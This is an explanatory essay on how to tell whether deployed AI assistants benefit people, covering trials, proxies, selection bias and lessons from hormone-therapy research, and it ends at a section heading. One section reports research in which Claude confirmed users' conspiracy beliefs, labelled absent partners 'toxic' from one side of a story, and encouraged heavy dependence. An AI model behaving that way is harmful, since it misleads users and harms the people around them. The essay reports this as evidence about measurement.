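# Which real-world outcomes can show that a deployed AI benefits people

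## What would count as evidence that an AI system benefits people?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, usually through a chat window. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and by September it reported 1.2 billion a week. These figures may count some people more than once. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers counted signed-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts could count as two users.

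The question a regulator or user has most reason to ask is whether people are better off than they would have been without the assistant. Even perfect counts of users, minutes or messages would not settle this, because these engagement metrics only measure how much people use a product. Evidence of benefit needs outcome indicators, which measure how people's lives go, such as their health, their income or how lonely they feel. It also needs some way of connecting those outcomes to the AI.

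### From use to outcome

Several steps separate opening a chatbot from being better off. Suppose a man wakes at night with a sudden, severe headache and describes it to a chatbot, which is use. He finds the answer clear and gives it a thumbs-up, which is satisfaction. Then he either goes to hospital or goes back to bed, which is behaviour that the answer may or may not have changed. The only outcome here is his health some weeks later, when he is either well or has lasting brain damage because the headache came from a bleed.

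Use is the easiest link to measure. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll of American adults, found that 32% had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots' advice to patients, cites KFF's finding that 41% of these users said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider, so the man with the headache is an ordinary case.

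A user's satisfaction with medical advice is weak evidence that the advice was right. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who sent a chatbot very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room, and either might have been pleased with the answer.

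Behaviour is harder to observe because it happens after the conversation ends. Studies of whether people act on a chatbot's view of their symptoms have mostly recorded what people intend to do, according to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*. Even a well-documented change in behaviour can be good or bad, depending on the circumstances. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) asked Polish adults whether they had ever skipped a medical visit because an AI suggested they didn't need it. The researchers rightly declined to treat a "yes" as evidence of harm, since skipping a visit saves time if the patient has a cold but can be fatal if they have a brain bleed.

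Whether an AI appears to help can depend on which outcome is measured. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya with more than 9,000 patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without advice from a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. Patient satisfaction was the same in both groups. Expert reviewers judged the notes of the AI-assisted officers to be clearly better, with odds of an appropriate treatment plan about 1.7 times as high. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, which includes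 no effect.

### Basic terms

The quality of the notes in Kenya is a proxy, which is a quantity researchers measure in place of the one that matters, because it is easier to observe. If good notes rise from 60 to 75 in 100 while treatment failures stay at 2 in 100, the proxy has improved without any change in the outcome.

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the AI. If 95 of 100 people who consult a chatbot about a headache are well a week later, and 94 of them would have been well anyway, the chatbot helped one person. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot, so researchers need a second group to estimate the counterfactual. People who never use chatbots are a poor choice because they may differ from users in age, health or other ways (selection bias).

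A randomised trial solves this by letting chance decide who gets the AI. Suppose 2,000 people with headaches are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, one with a chatbot and one without. A week later, 950 are well in the chatbot group and 940 in the other. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval, the usual statistical margin, runs from about one point worse with the chatbot to three points better. Detecting small effects on common outcomes, or almost any effect on rare ones, takes a very large trial.

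Studies also use different scales, and researchers compare them by expressing effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the ordinary spread between people:

effect = (average with the AI − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If people with the AI average 46 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100, people without it average 50, and the standard deviation is 20, the effect is −4 ÷ 20, or −0.2 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, this shift moves someone from the middle of the group to a point where about 42% of people are less lonely. The change is modest for one person but would be large across a billion people.

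### What "better off" means

Philosophers have never agreed on what makes a life go well. The Gradient essay *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* reviews the main theories, and the choice between them affects which indicators to use.

On desire-satisfaction theories, people benefit when they get what they want, however they feel about it. The natural evidence is what people choose, whether they finish the task they brought to the AI, and how much money they would accept to give it up. Hedonism holds that benefit consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, so the relevant evidence is surveys of mood, anxiety and loneliness. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Here the evidence includes survival, skills tested without the AI's help, and time spent with friends.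 Some frameworks mix these theories, such as the psychologist Martin Seligman's PERMA, which combines positive emotions with engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement.

If the chatbot wrongly reassures the man with the headache, he gets the reassurance he wanted and feels calmer that night, but his health is still in danger. The disagreement between theories of well-being fades with time in this case, since he also wanted to live and will feel much worse if the bleed goes untreated. With a companion chatbot, it may never fade. A user may enjoy the chatbot's company for years, want nothing else and gradually stop seeing friends. She has gained by her own wishes and feelings, but an objective-list theorist will say that she has lost something important, and no measurement can settle that dispute.

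The Gradient proposes measuring wellbeing without an agreed theory of it, using imperfect but workable measures and remembering that a wellbeing score is not wellbeing itself. That seems right, provided evaluators draw indicators from more than one theory. If people get what they want, feel better and are healthier, they have benefited on any of the theories. If only some of the indicators improve, evaluators have to publish the mixed result, and anyone who claims a benefit has to say which theory the claim relies on.

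### Whose benefit

The user of an AI system is often not the only person it affects, or even the main one. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers used the system, and the outcomes were those of their patients. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes users from affected people and includes both direct effects, such as discrimination at a job interview, and indirect ones, such as a change in someone's access to resources.

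Effects on the whole population can differ from effects on users. A chatbot that sent every user with a headache to the emergency department would miss no brain bleeds, but it would lengthen the wait for patients who had never used it. Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that chatbots made people rate their symptoms as more urgent, but they recommended watching for it as use grows. Similarly, if 100 people apply for ten jobs, a chatbot that polishes application letters may improve its users' chances without increasing the number of jobs.

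An AI can raise average life satisfaction while leaving most users worse off. Suppose that, of 100 users, ten gain 10 points on a life-satisfaction scale and ninety lose half a point. The average rises by 0.55 points, so researchers who reported only the average would present this as a benefit. They can do better by reporting results separately for groups such as teenagers or people with depression, and by examining the worst outcomes as well as the typical ones. But they can't just count the people who benefited, because that would require knowing how each person would have fared without the AI.

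### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

Developers test their models extensively before release, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, which are the system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, which are the longer-term consequences of people using it. Benchmarks measure first-order effects. The paper argues that their biggest weakness is leaving out how people interpret and act on those outputs.

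Bean and colleagues measured how much this omission can matter. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what level of care was needed. Some participants could consult one of three LLMs; the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the group without LLMs did better. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. And although a relevant condition came up in at least 65% of conversations with each model, many users did not include it in their final answer.

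Conventional tests did not predict this. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the corresponding medical exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients did better, and their scores on naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores.

The models in that study date from 2024, and better design can close some of the gap. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of a Google symptom checker on 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app. Versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than one that let the user lead. In a blind comparison, the system's lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of doctors reading the same conversations. This is strong evidence about diagnosis, gathered from people with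 real symptoms. But all five groups used an AI, so there was no comparison group without one, and the study didn't measure whether people's health later improved.

Poor test results have the same limitation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on written cases and found that it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. That result is alarming and reason enough to fix the product, but it does not show how many real users followed such advice or what would have happened to them otherwise.

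The missing information exists only after release. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide it into three kinds:

- Integration information covers where AI models end up: which applications contain them and which industries adopt them. For the headache example, this means knowing which health apps and hospital advice lines run on a given model. The companies that host models usually hold it.
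- Usage information covers what people do with an application. It would include how many people ask about headaches and what answers they get. Application developers usually hold it, and some publish summaries, as in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).
- Impact and incident information covers what happens to people and society as a result. Much of it lies outside AI companies, in surveys, employment statistics and records of accidents.

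Stein and colleagues were writing about risk, so the two data points they suggest governments request about impact are misuse statistics and incident reports. A regulator with only these could tell whether an assistant was doing less harm than a year ago, but not whether it was doing good. Their wider list of sources, which includes surveys of affected people and figures on income and employment, is more useful for judging benefit.

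They also argue that the three kinds of information need linking, which may be the hardest part. The chatbot company's log covers only the conversation, while the hospital's record starts when the patient arrives and will include the chatbot only if the patient brings it up. Of 519 people in the Polish survey who reported using AI before a medical visit, 82.5% said they had not told the doctor. The survey did not confirm that each visit took place, and it recruited participants through social media, so the true rate may differ. Still, a researcher with full access to hospital files could not count on finding out who had used an AI. Linking the files to chat logs would raise serious privacy problems, which Stein and colleagues suggest reducing through anonymised analysis and logs that users choose to donate.

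### Five qualities of a good indicator

Not every measurement taken after release is worth having. A good outcome indicator has five qualities.

1. It measures what matters. Survival without disability after a brain bleed passes this test. A thumbs-up does not.
2. Researchers can attribute it to the AI. There has to be a credible comparison with what would have happened otherwise, ideally from a randomised trial.
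3. It arrives soon enough to act on. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models.
4. It covers those affected, including people who never chose to use the AI and the minority who may fare much worse than the average.
5. It is hard to game. A company should not be able to improve the figure without improving people's lives, since a measure tends to lose its value as evidence once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law).

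These qualities often conflict. Deaths and hospital admissions were the most important outcomes recorded in the Kenyan trial, and they are difficult to fake. But there were only 33 of them, and detecting a modest difference in events that rare could take more than 100,000 patients. The trial's main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, was more common and still quick to appear, but it combined events of very different severity. Even with this more common outcome, the result was too imprecise to rule out a small benefit.

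## Why are usage, ratings and users' own judgments not enough?

Outcome indicators can take months to arrive, but AI companies can learn within hours how many people came back, how many clicked the thumbs-up and, if they run a survey, what users think the product has done for them. Companies would have little reason to collect data that is harder to get if these signals rose and fell with the real benefit.

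### The case for trusting users

Adults usually know what they need better than a company or a regulator does. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year has had hundreds of chances to stop. Usage data cost little to collect and cover every user, including the many who would never volunteer for a trial. On a desire-satisfaction theory of wellbeing, getting what one freely chooses is close to being the benefit itself.

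In August 2025, METR, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, began a trial that paid software developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they had chosen, about half of them without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that a growing share of developers would not take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed were leaving some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The lower pay probably put some people off too, since METR had paid $150 an hour in an earlier trial, but those who declined were still skilled developers turning down paid work they knew well.

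In surveys, users also say they value AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, found that 34% used chatbots for health. Of these users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful, which leaves only 5% who got little or nothing from it.

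Users could be satisfied with an AI and be no better off for using it. To find out whether that happens, researchers have to record users' real-world outcomes as well as their usage, ratings or judgments.

### Ratings of conversations that could do harm

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

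A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are. The researchers therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these results. It comes in three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential arises when the AI could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for instance by regularly asking it whether they are a good person.
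- Action distortion potential arises when the user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI. Some users had it write their romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word.

One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger version's grades fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the rates are best read as rough estimates.

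Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The rate for each of the other two kinds was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. When the researchers also counted moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use.

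Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were well below average for conversations with signs that users had acted in ways they regretted. For example, some sent a message the AI had drafted and then wrote that they regretted it instantly, or that "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Some then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

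The study compared different conversations and did not follow the same users over time. The low ratings after regretted actions are also partly built into the method, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. No one knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The study is therefore weak evidence that people prefer being misled, but much better evidence that a thumbs-up cannot be used to tell true reassurance from false, since both feel the same to the person receiving them.

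The study also gives a reason to distrust engagement metrics. In one group of conversations with severe reliance on the AI, users had 40 to more than 300 exchanges. They asked the AI things as basic as whether to shower or eat first, and some said they could not make decisions alone. A company that judged success by messages per user would rate this heavy use as a very good result.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

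A thumbs-up takes a second and may reflect little more than mood. People might judge better when the question is concrete, concerns work they know well and comes after weeks of experience. METR's first trial tested this almost by accident (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects where they had an average of five years' experience. Whether they could use AI on each task was decided at random. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

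The developers had timed the tasks themselves, so they knew how long each one took, but they could not observe how long it would have taken without AI. Nobody did the same task twice, and each person had only about 15 tasks of varying difficulty to compare. Outside experts in economics and machine learning did no better, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and is now out of date. In METR's second trial, with later tools, ten developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures probably underestimate the time saved, because the developers and tasks missing from the trial were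 those that people expected AI to help most.

Progress has continued since. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those who had the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6. The pilot had no group without AI, so it measures only the gain between the two models.

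The developers who refused to give up AI in late 2025 were therefore probably right that it helped them. They may also have valued AI for making their work less tiring, even when it didn't make the work faster. People's estimates of how much AI helps are harder to trust. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was asked. METR attributes this gap to people using AI for tasks that it makes quick but that matter less, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that didn't need one.

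Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

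Whether these errors matter depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to use a cheap tool only needs to know whether it helps, but a government weighing AI's benefits against its costs needs to know how much it helps, and self-reports are poor evidence for that.

### Pupils' practice scores and what they learned

In education, usage, ratings or users' own judgments can suggest the opposite of what learning results show. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied pupils learning mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the randomised trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey, with four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

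One group practised with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Another used a tutoring version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and a third had no AI. All of them later took a test without help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
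|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% more | About the same |

These are relative changes. If pupils without AI had solved 40 of 100 practice problems, those with the standard chatbot would have solved about 59 and those with the tutor about 91. If the pupils without AI then scored 60 on the test, the chatbot group would have scored about 50 and the tutor group 60.

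A company that tracked correct answers during practice would have concluded that both products worked, and that the tutor worked especially well. The test showed that the standard chatbot did harm and that the tutor's main benefit was avoiding that harm. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an abstract of the same research, attributes the harm to pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

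Asking the pupils would not have revealed the problem. According to Knowledge at Wharton, those who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning, understandably, since they had just seen themselves get more problems right.

GPT-4 is out of date, and a modern assistant makes far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. That would help if wrong answers caused the lower test scores. But if scores fell because pupils relied on the chatbot instead of thinking through the problems themselves, a more accurate one could lead them to rely on it more. The better result for the tutoring version suggests that design matters more here than accuracy, although one trial in one school cannot establish how far that applies elsewhere.

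### What people answer when asked about their lives

Broader questions can capture what ratings and task times miss. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. They were asked what they most wanted from AI and whether AI had ever taken a step towards it. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 81% said it had.

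That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single useful answer could count as having "ever taken a step". The interviews also included only account holders who chose to respond. Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who had already found enough value to continue, so people who tried a chatbot, found it useless and left were probably not included. It also acknowledges that the interview asked about hopes before concerns.

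The longer answers are more informative because people could describe a benefit and a harm together. About 16% mentioned emotional support as a benefit and 12% mentioned emotional dependence, and people who valued the support were three times as likely as others to fear dependence. One user in South Korea talked to Claude more during a difficult period with a friend, because it seemed to understand, and later called this a stupid choice that had ended the friendship. The user might well have given those conversations a thumbs-up at the time.

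The interviews also suggest that other people sometimes notice effects of AI that its users miss. Among teachers, 24% reported signs that AI was weakening people's ability to think, presumably describing their pupils, compared with 16% of students. The teachers may be wrong, and Knowledge at Wharton describes teachers as too worried about AI and too quick to dismiss its advantages. But the gap is consistent with the Turkish trial, in which pupils misjudged their own progress.

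Polling the general public avoids hearing only from satisfied customers. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports what the 3,488 adults in Pew's June survey thought about using chatbots for emotional support. 39% said that chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said that they do more to help. The split was 36% to 17% for depression and 29% to 22% for stress. Around three in ten were unsure on each question.

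Most of these people were judging chatbots' effects on others. A few months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that one in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about loneliness, with 49% choosing "hurt" and 23% "help". But only a fifth of that age group used chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). These answers about loneliness are good evidence of public opinion, which may influence regulation, but poor evidence of how chatbots affect lonely people.

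People are more likely to say that chatbots have helped them than hurt them. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a poll of 496 Americans, 40% had never used a chatbot. Among the rest, about 75% reported no change in their own loneliness from using chatbots, 17% an improvement and 8% (only about 25 people) a worsening. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026) likewise found that more people thought chatbots helped their productivity, knowledge and creativity than thought chatbots hurt them.

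People's answers about themselves are the better evidence, since they draw on experience. But they require people to work out how things would have gone without the AI, which the developers in METR's study failed to do. Someone who feels less lonely than last year may have a chatbot, a new job and a new flatmate, and can't reliably tell how much each one helped.

### When these signals are most likely to mislead

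Usage and ratings show that people want a product, and they are the quickest way to find failures that users notice at once. If code will not run or a cited article does not exist, users can give a thumbs-down the same day, long before any trial could report results. Unreliability was the most common worry in Anthropic's interviews, raised by 27% of people, and users are well placed to report the errors they can check. If use falls sharply after an update, companies should treat it as a warning and not wait for a randomised trial to confirm it.

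These signals are much less reliable when outcomes are delayed, because people give their verdict before the outcome is known. The Turkish pupils solved their practice problems before the test, and the man with the headache from the previous section would rate his chatbot before anyone knew whether he had a brain bleed. If he died because of the advice, his rating would remain unchanged. A survey of current users would also leave out many of those who fared worst. Companies could reduce the problem by asking people again some weeks later, including those who have stopped using the product.

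Asking people later does not reveal effects they never notice. Users who believed in a conspiracy that Claude had confirmed were still content with the conversation, and developers misjudged their speed even after finishing all their tasks. In such cases someone has to check the belief against the facts, or compare the work with similar work done without AI.

Users are also badly placed to report spillovers, the effects of their use on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains in output, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. The figures come from a vendor, and there was no randomised comparison, so AI may not be the only cause. If the pattern is real, a developer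 could truthfully report working faster while colleagues lost more time than the developer saved.

In private life, users can rate the advice an AI gives them, but the ratings leave out other people affected by it, who may not even know that an AI was involved. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, and some users ended relationships based on such judgments.

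## How can the effect of AI be separated from other causes?

If a survey finds that people who use a companion chatbot are lonelier than people who don't, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, lonely people may have turned to it for company, or both.

### Why users and non-users differ

On a loneliness scale from 0 to 100, suppose that chatbot users average 52 and non-users 45. Suppose also that the users would have averaged 56 without the chatbot, a figure no survey can observe. Then:

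difference between users and non-users = effect on users + difference there would have been anyway

52 − 45 = (52 − 56) + (56 − 45)

7 = −4 + 11

The chatbot makes its users four points less lonely, but they are still seven points lonelier than non-users. The equation holds for any numbers because it only subtracts and adds back the 56, the users' average without the chatbot. Its last term is the selection bias, which can also make a harmful product look beneficial. If the users were sociable people who would have averaged 40 without the chatbot, and it made them two points lonelier, they would still be three points less lonely than non-users.

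A bigger survey would only make the misleading result more precise. Researchers can compare users with non-users of the same age, income and living arrangements, but this removes only the part of the bias that those facts explain. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) gives two examples of the bias that remains, and both apply equally well to chatbots. Depression may lead people to use social media more, which is reverse causation. A breakup may also both lower someone's mood and leave them with free evenings to spend online.

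Following the same people over time removes the effect of fixed differences between them, but changes that the AI didn't cause can still look like its effects. If users' loneliness falls from 56 to 52 between January and June, and non-users' loneliness also falls by four points, the drop among users is not evidence that the chatbot helped. People may also start using a chatbot when they are loneliest, and many of them would have recovered somewhat anyway.

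Selective drop-out can make a useless product look effective. Suppose 100 people with an average loneliness score of 56 start using a chatbot that does nothing for any of them. Over a year, half of their scores fall to 46 and half rise to 66 for unrelated reasons. If the lonelier half stop using the chatbot, a survey of the remaining users will show a ten-point improvement.

### The case of hormone replacement therapy

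These errors misled doctors for years about hormone replacement therapy, which relieves symptoms of menopause such as hot flushes. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) reports that American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because studies suggested that the hormones also prevented heart disease. A 1998 analysis pooled those studies and found about a third less coronary heart disease among women taking the usual combination of oestrogen and progestin.

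The Women's Health Initiative then tested the combination in a randomised trial of more than 16,000 women. In 2002 it reported 29% more coronary heart disease in the hormone group than in the placebo group (95% confidence interval 2% to 63%).

The obvious suspicion was that women who chose hormones had been healthier to begin with. Later work also found mistakes in how the earlier studies had handled time. Suissa describes one that followed 1,098 women after heart bypass surgery and counted 92 of them as hormone users, although 50 of the 92 started hormones only during the follow-up. A woman who had surgery in 1972 and began treatment in 1982 counted as a user for the whole decade, even though she had to survive that decade to become one. Women who died before starting hormones were counted as non-users. Counting this "immortal time" as hormone use could have produced much of the 62% lower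 mortality that the study reported among users, even if the hormones had no effect.

A chatbot study would repeat the mistake if it defined long-term users as people with two years of continuous use and compared them with everyone else. Anyone who felt worse after three months and quit would be counted in the comparison group, making that group's results look worse.

Many of the observational studies also began with women already taking hormones. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains that the extra heart attacks in the randomised trials came mainly in the first years of use, and that most current users had passed that period before the observational studies began.

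*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the studies that had suggested a benefit. It compared women who were just starting hormones with women who were not, and followed both groups from that moment, as a trial would. The large benefit disappeared. New users had 42% more coronary heart disease than non-users in the first two years, though the confidence interval ran from 8% less to 120% more, and about the same amount over the whole follow-up. This suggests that observational data can produce results close to a trial's if researchers use them to answer the same question.

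The trial had a limitation of its own. Most of its participants started treatment long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already raised, whereas women usually start around menopause. A later analysis of the Women's Health Initiative trials, *Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Risk of Cardiovascular Disease by Age*, split the women by time since menopause:

| Years since menopause | Coronary heart disease, hormones compared with placebo | 95% confidence interval |
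|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 24% less | 50% less to 16% more |
| 10 to 19 | 10% more | 16% less to 45% more |
| 20 or more | 28% more | 3% to 58% more |

This pattern is the basis of the "timing hypothesis", that hormones protect the heart only if women start them early. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, called the trend nonsignificant and noted that it came mainly from women taking oestrogen alone. Strokes increased in women of all ages. But *Menopausal hormone therapy and women's health*, a review of reviews, cites four pooled analyses of randomised trials in which younger women had less heart disease and lower mortality.

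The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, has since moved towards the second view. In February 2026 it approved labels for six hormone products without the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that some doctors thought the process behind the change was flawed. Long-term safety data on younger women would still be welcome, according to The Medical Letter.

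This does not support the old claim that hormones protect women's hearts in general. But the result of a randomised trial may not hold for people unlike its participants. For example, we might learn little about how a chatbot affects teenagers from a sound trial whose participants are mostly middle-aged office workers.

### Why national statistics cannot settle the matter

An evaluator might hope to escape selection bias by ignoring who uses AI and asking whether the whole country is doing better. The trouble is dilution. If 30% of people use an assistant and it raises their life satisfaction by 0.10 SD, then, leaving aside any effect on non-users:

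change in the national average = share who use it × effect on each user = 0.30 × 0.10 SD = 0.03 SD

On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is 0.06 points. In a country of 50 million adults, that could mean 15 million people gained 0.2 points on average while the rest saw no average change, which would be worth knowing about.

A survey that questions 1,000 different people each year is too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.06 points. The 95% margin of error on the change between two years is 1.96 × 2 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.18 points, which is three times the effect. With 150,000 people a year, the margin falls to 0.014 points, well below the effect. If people took up the assistant gradually over three years, the annual rise would be 0.02 points, only just above that margin.

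Even the large survey cannot show what caused the change. Lower inflation, a mild winter or a popular election result could each move average life satisfaction by 0.06 points. Life satisfaction could also rise in a good year while a harmful assistant was spreading. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers need to study people whose use of it changed for reasons unrelated to how their lives were going.

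### Randomised encouragement

The cleanest such reason is chance. Researchers usually can't forbid people to use a product that is free and popular, but they can encourage a random half of their volunteers to use it, perhaps with a paid subscription and a lesson. Suppose that 50% of the encouraged half end up using the assistant, against 30% of the others, and that average life satisfaction is 7.04 in the first group and 7.00 in the second. The researchers compare the two halves as chance created them, including everyone who ignored the offer, and then scale up:

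effect of use = difference in outcome ÷ difference in use = 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.2 points

Only a fifth of the encouraged group changed their behaviour, which dilutes the measured effect. The division corrects for this dilution but does not reduce statistical noise. Comparing users with non-users inside the trial would give a bigger contrast but reintroduce the selection bias.

The calculation is valid only if the encouragement affects people's lives solely by changing their use of the assistant. A sociable weekly class, for example, might cheer people up even if they never opened the chatbot afterwards. The encouragement must also not put anyone off using the assistant. Even then, the 0.2 points apply only to people whom the offer persuaded to use it. The effect may be quite different for people who would have used it anyway and for those who would refuse it regardless.

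### Deactivation

Once most people use a product, it is easier to measure its effect by paying some of them to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the sites of 36 services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group.

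The control group abstained for one day because, if only one group has to give something up, its members may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, or may drop out in larger numbers. Asking everyone to abstain reduces both problems, but drop-out was still unequal. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey of the abstinence period, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. The bonus for abstaining, which was $80 for two weeks and under $6 for one day, may explain some of the gap. Unequal drop-out can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the results to allow for this and got similar estimates, which is reassuring to the extent that the recorded characteristics of the people who left explain why they left.

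A deactivation trial measures what happens when people who are used to a tool lose it for a while. The result shows the effect of having AI only if stopping reverses whatever starting did. That is doubtful for skills, which may take months to fade or return, and for the first days without the tool, when people haven't yet found alternatives. The trial also leaves out the people who value AI most, because participants must be willing to stop for the payment, here $40 a week. Braghieri and colleagues add that the payment itself might improve someone's mood.

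### Staggered rollout

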